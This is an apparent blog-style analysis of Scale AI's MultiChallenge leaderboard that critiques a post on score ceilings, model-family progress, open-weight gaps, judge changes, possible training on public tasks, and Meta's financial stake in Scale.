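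Even in March, the convergence was weak evidence of a ceiling. The three models dated from August and November 2025, and two of them were successive releases from the same company. Their similar scores showed that two developers were about equally good at the end of 2025, but gave little basis for predicting how the next models would perform.

Scores may still be capped below 100 percent because no reasonable answer can pass some tasks and the judge fails some good answers, but GPT 6.1 Sol's score of about 82 percent limits how large both problems can be. Leaving aside undeserved passes and a few points of chance, impossible tasks can account for at most 18 percent of the maximum score. The judge must also pass at least about 82 percent of that model's good answers, because otherwise even perfect work would have scored lower.

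The October top three on Scale Labs' overview page doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which lead some of Scale's other benchmarks. Either they scored below 75.52 or Scale hasn't tested them on MultiChallenge, so a better model may already exist.

### Progress within model families

Gupta and Siegel write that Gemini nearly doubled its score from its earliest generation to its latest. That is consistent with the 36.35 scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the oldest Gemini model on the leaderboard, but it compares a small, fast model with Gemini 3 Pro, a large one that reasons before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

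Claude had a higher starting point, because the oldest Claude on the list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was already running in its thinking mode and scored 51.58. Even so, later Claude models improved little. Claude Opus 4 scored 58.62 with thinking and Opus 4.5 scored 58.97, while Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4. (The post calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet the strongest model at the benchmark's launch, but the January 2025 paper had Claude 3.5 Sonnet in first place, and 3.7 only came out in February.)

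Reasoning makes a large difference to scores. GPT-5.1 scored 63.41 in its Thinking version and 51.23 in its faster Instant version. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 39.43. GPT-5.1 Thinking therefore gained 24 points over GPT-4.1, while Instant gained only about half as much. If a chart starts one model family with a non-reasoning model and another with a reasoning model, the first family will seem to improve faster.

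Gupta and Siegel also saw a plateau in the GPT models, between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 69.23, 5.8 points higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking, but this does not necessarily contradict their finding. Pro models use more computation per answer, which could explain the whole gain, since o3-pro also scored 5.8 points higher than the ordinary o3.

GPT-6.1 Sol is much stronger evidence, because it scored 18.5 points higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking and isn't an expensive variant. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) that it cost less than a quarter as much per task as OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra.

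### How far open-weight models trail

Gupta and Siegel say that open models have to close a gap of 15 to 20 points. They name DeepSeek V3.1 (46.10), GPT-OSS 120B (45.34) and Qwen3 235B (41.22), which trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 19.6 to 24.5 points.

The post left out the two best open-weight models on Scale AI's own leaderboard. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 61.39 in February, and its predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 55.42. Moonshot has published the weights of both, and the Aggregate Digest discusses K2.5 under open-weight and niche models. The post said that open models trailed by 15 to 20 points, but the best one was then 4.3 points behind the top model in the post.

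The gap then grew, as the table above shows, because the leaders improved while Kimi K2.5's score stayed the same. By April the gap was 14 points, close to what the post had claimed. The 20.6-point gap in October is between a new closed model and an open one from the start of the year, so it probably overstates how far behind open models now are.

Open models look better in developers' own figures. LLM Stats' *Multi-Challenge*, a page of self-reported scores, ranks Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B first, with 67.6. None of the page's 18 scores is independently checked, and the page doesn't identify the judge each developer used, so the scores can't be placed on Scale's list. At least some come from the old judge, GPT-4o, because the OpenAI models on the page are in the same order as in GPT-4o's scoring.

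### The same models under both versions

A few models have scores from both before and after the update. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 in OpenAI's test with the original judge, GPT-4o, and 39.43 on Scale's updated leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the old leaderboard in April 2025 with 51.9 and has 53.62 on the updated one. Judging by these two models, the update barely changed scores.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports MultiChallenge scores with o3-mini as the only judge. All five models that appear both there and on Scale's new leaderboard score lower on the leaderboard.

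| Model | OpenAI, 2025 (o3-mini as judge) | Scale, 2026 (Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, revised tasks) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 63.19 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.3 | 58.99 | −3.3 |
| o3 | 60.4 | 56.62 | −3.8 |
| o4-mini | 57.5 | 44.90 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 39.43 | −6.8 |

So GPT-5 had a published score of 69.6 seven months before the post asked whether 66 was a ceiling.

None of these pairs shows what caused a difference, because several things changed at once:

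new score − old score = judge + tasks + model version + settings + chance

Only the combined effect of the changes is known, which for GPT-4.1 was a gain of 1.1 points. Each change may have had almost no effect, or larger effects may have offset each other. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to o3-mini had raised GPT-4.1's score by 7.9 points, so the switch to Gemini might also have raised it by about 8 while the revised tasks lowered it by about 7.

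Gemini 2.5 Pro's results before and after the update are hard to compare because the model was still an experimental release in April 2025, and Google changed it before the final version. The model also now grades its own answers, which may have raised its score.

The GPT-5 scores may reflect different settings, since OpenAI ran the model at high reasoning effort and Scale Labs lists it only as "gpt-5-thinking". For o3 and o4-mini, both companies state high effort, and the dates in Scale's model names suggest that it tested the original releases. The drops in those two models' scores could still come from the judge, the tasks, chance or other differences in how the companies ran the models. But o3 lost 3.8 points and o4-mini lost 12.6, which widened the gap between them from 2.9 to 11.7 points. As the judge, o3-mini may have scored the related model o4-mini too high, or something may have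 gone wrong in one of the runs.

The differences vary too much for a fixed correction to convert old scores into new ones. Subtracting the average difference of 6.6 points from OpenAI's figures would overstate o4-mini's new score by 6 points and understate GPT-5 mini's by 3.

The table suggests that Gemini is a stricter judge than o3-mini, because all five scores fell even though the revisions probably made the tasks slightly easier. OpenAI and Scale each chose their judge because they found it more accurate than an earlier one, but the two judges' scores seem to differ by several points, so at least one judge must be too lenient or too strict.

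### The odd result for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.02 without thinking but 37.15 with thinking at its maximum setting, a gap that is hard to believe. The lower score is about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Scale Labs added both results in February and still listed them in April, without commenting on the gap.

Opus 4.6 introduced what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. Developers now choose an effort level of low, medium, high or max (Artificial Analysis, 2026) instead of limiting how much text the model may produce while it reasons.

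Nothing else points to a 19-point loss from thinking, though longer thinking can make a model worse if it leads the model to abandon a good answer or lose track of a simple request. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the model did best at maximum effort on most tests. The exception was the command-line test TerminalBench, where it scored 46 percent with thinking and 49 percent without. On VisualToolBench, another Scale benchmark, The Aggregate Digest ranked Opus 4.6 with thinking just behind the two leaders in March.

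A technical fault seems more likely. At maximum effort, Opus 4.6 produced about twice as much text as Opus 4.5 in Artificial Analysis' tests. If Scale capped the length of each reply, the model may have reached the cap before it finished, leaving an empty or incomplete answer for the judge to fail. If thinking had no effect on the complete answers, about 34 percent of all answers (roughly 92 of 273) must have been empty or incomplete to lower the score from 56.02 to about 37 (0.66 × 56.02). Anyone with the saved answers could check this in minutes.

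The result matters for the post's verdict on Claude. Gupta and Siegel judge Claude's progress by Opus 4.5 and mention neither result for Opus 4.6. As an illustration, if thinking had helped Opus 4.6 as much as it helped GPT-5.1, Opus 4.6 would have scored about 68 and led the February leaderboard. If a fault kept the model's answers from reaching the judge, it lowered the score far more than any plausible judging error would, and a better judge would not fix it.

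### Whether models have trained on the tasks

The tasks and grading tool that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues released have been public since January 2025, so any developer can train on them, deliberately or by accidentally including them in text collected from the web. The conversations don't contain the final answers, but the rubric questions required by the grading tool often give the solution away. A model that has learned to connect the Chicago dinner with a question about nuts no longer has to use the allergy information from the conversation.

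Scale Labs says it features a model only "the FIRST TIME when an organization encounters the prompts". Applied literally to MultiChallenge, this rule would exclude nearly every organization. For example, OpenAI was publishing its own MultiChallenge scores in April 2025, yet Scale has since listed GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT 6.1 Sol.

The rule offers no real protection for MultiChallenge and makes more sense for secret tasks. Scale Labs placed it below a promise that its private datasets "can't be gamed" on an older version of its overview page. The current page describes a mix of private and open datasets but keeps the rule unchanged.

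Developers can also raise their scores without training on the tasks themselves. They might test many versions of a model and release the one that scores best, in which case part of its score is luck. They might also directly train the skills that the benchmark tests. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 to pick out information from earlier messages and cites MultiChallenge as a useful measure of this. If such training also helps in other conversations, the higher score reflects a real improvement.

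Some of the progress is surely real. GPT-5.1 Thinking beat GPT-5.1 Instant by 12 points, and OpenAI seems unlikely to have exposed only one of them to the tasks. Several competitors' scores also rose, though all of these companies had access to the same files.

Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, Google's score rose by 13 points on MultiChallenge, from 65.67 to 78.70, but by less than 4 on Scale's spoken version, from 54.65 to 58.41. Training on the public text tasks could explain the difference, but so could difficulty understanding speech or the spoken benchmark's stricter grading, which requires an answer to meet about four criteria instead of one. The true gain on the spoken version could also be considerably larger, because the newer score has an interval of ±4.5.

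Scale could check whether models were trained on the tasks by writing 100 new ones by the 2025 method, keeping them private and comparing each model's scores on the old and new sets. At the 2025 pace, annotators would need about 120 hours to write them. A model that scores 80 on the old tasks would have to score about 9 points lower on the new ones for the difference to be statistically significant, so the test would detect heavy training on the tasks but not a mild effect.

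The comparison should include models that are unlikely to have seen the tasks, to check that the new set isn't simply harder. GPT-4.1 is a reasonable candidate because, according to OpenAI, its knowledge ends in June 2024, seven months before the tasks came out. (OpenAI could still have used them in the last stages of training.)

### Meta's stake in Scale

Scale also has financial ties to Meta, one of the developers it ranks. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, reported that Meta was buying 49 percent of Scale in June 2025. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a few colleagues but was to stay on Scale's board. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) adds that the stake carries no voting rights.

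Muse Spark entered the MultiChallenge leaderboard in April 2026 in first place, 4.2 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced it on 8 April as the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that grew out of Meta's recruitment of Wang. Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

The March ranking contained no Meta model, so Meta's stake in Scale AI can't have inflated a Meta score there. The score of Meta's Muse Spark doesn't show favouritism either, because Google's model was the judge, and Google and OpenAI have both since overtaken Meta. In October, Meta's models led at least five of the 19 lists on Scale Labs' overview page and took all three top places in finance, law and crisis support. The reason could simply be that they perform well in these areas.

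Meta could also have an advantage without anyone acting dishonestly. Scale sells training data, and O'Brien quotes the company as saying the deal would "substantially expand" its business with Meta. If the people who write Scale's training conversations follow guidelines similar to those behind MultiChallenge, a model trained on their work will have been trained on conversations like those in the test. Scale has also supplied other leading developers, who could benefit in the same way.

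The risk is greater on Scale's private benchmarks, where outsiders have to trust the company that owns the questions. With MultiChallenge, a university or a rival could test whether Muse Spark's lead was real by giving the public tasks to both Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro and having human raters grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. To reproduce Muse Spark's score of 75.52, they would also need the 54 revised tasks, the exact instructions Scale gives the judge and the settings it used for Muse Spark.
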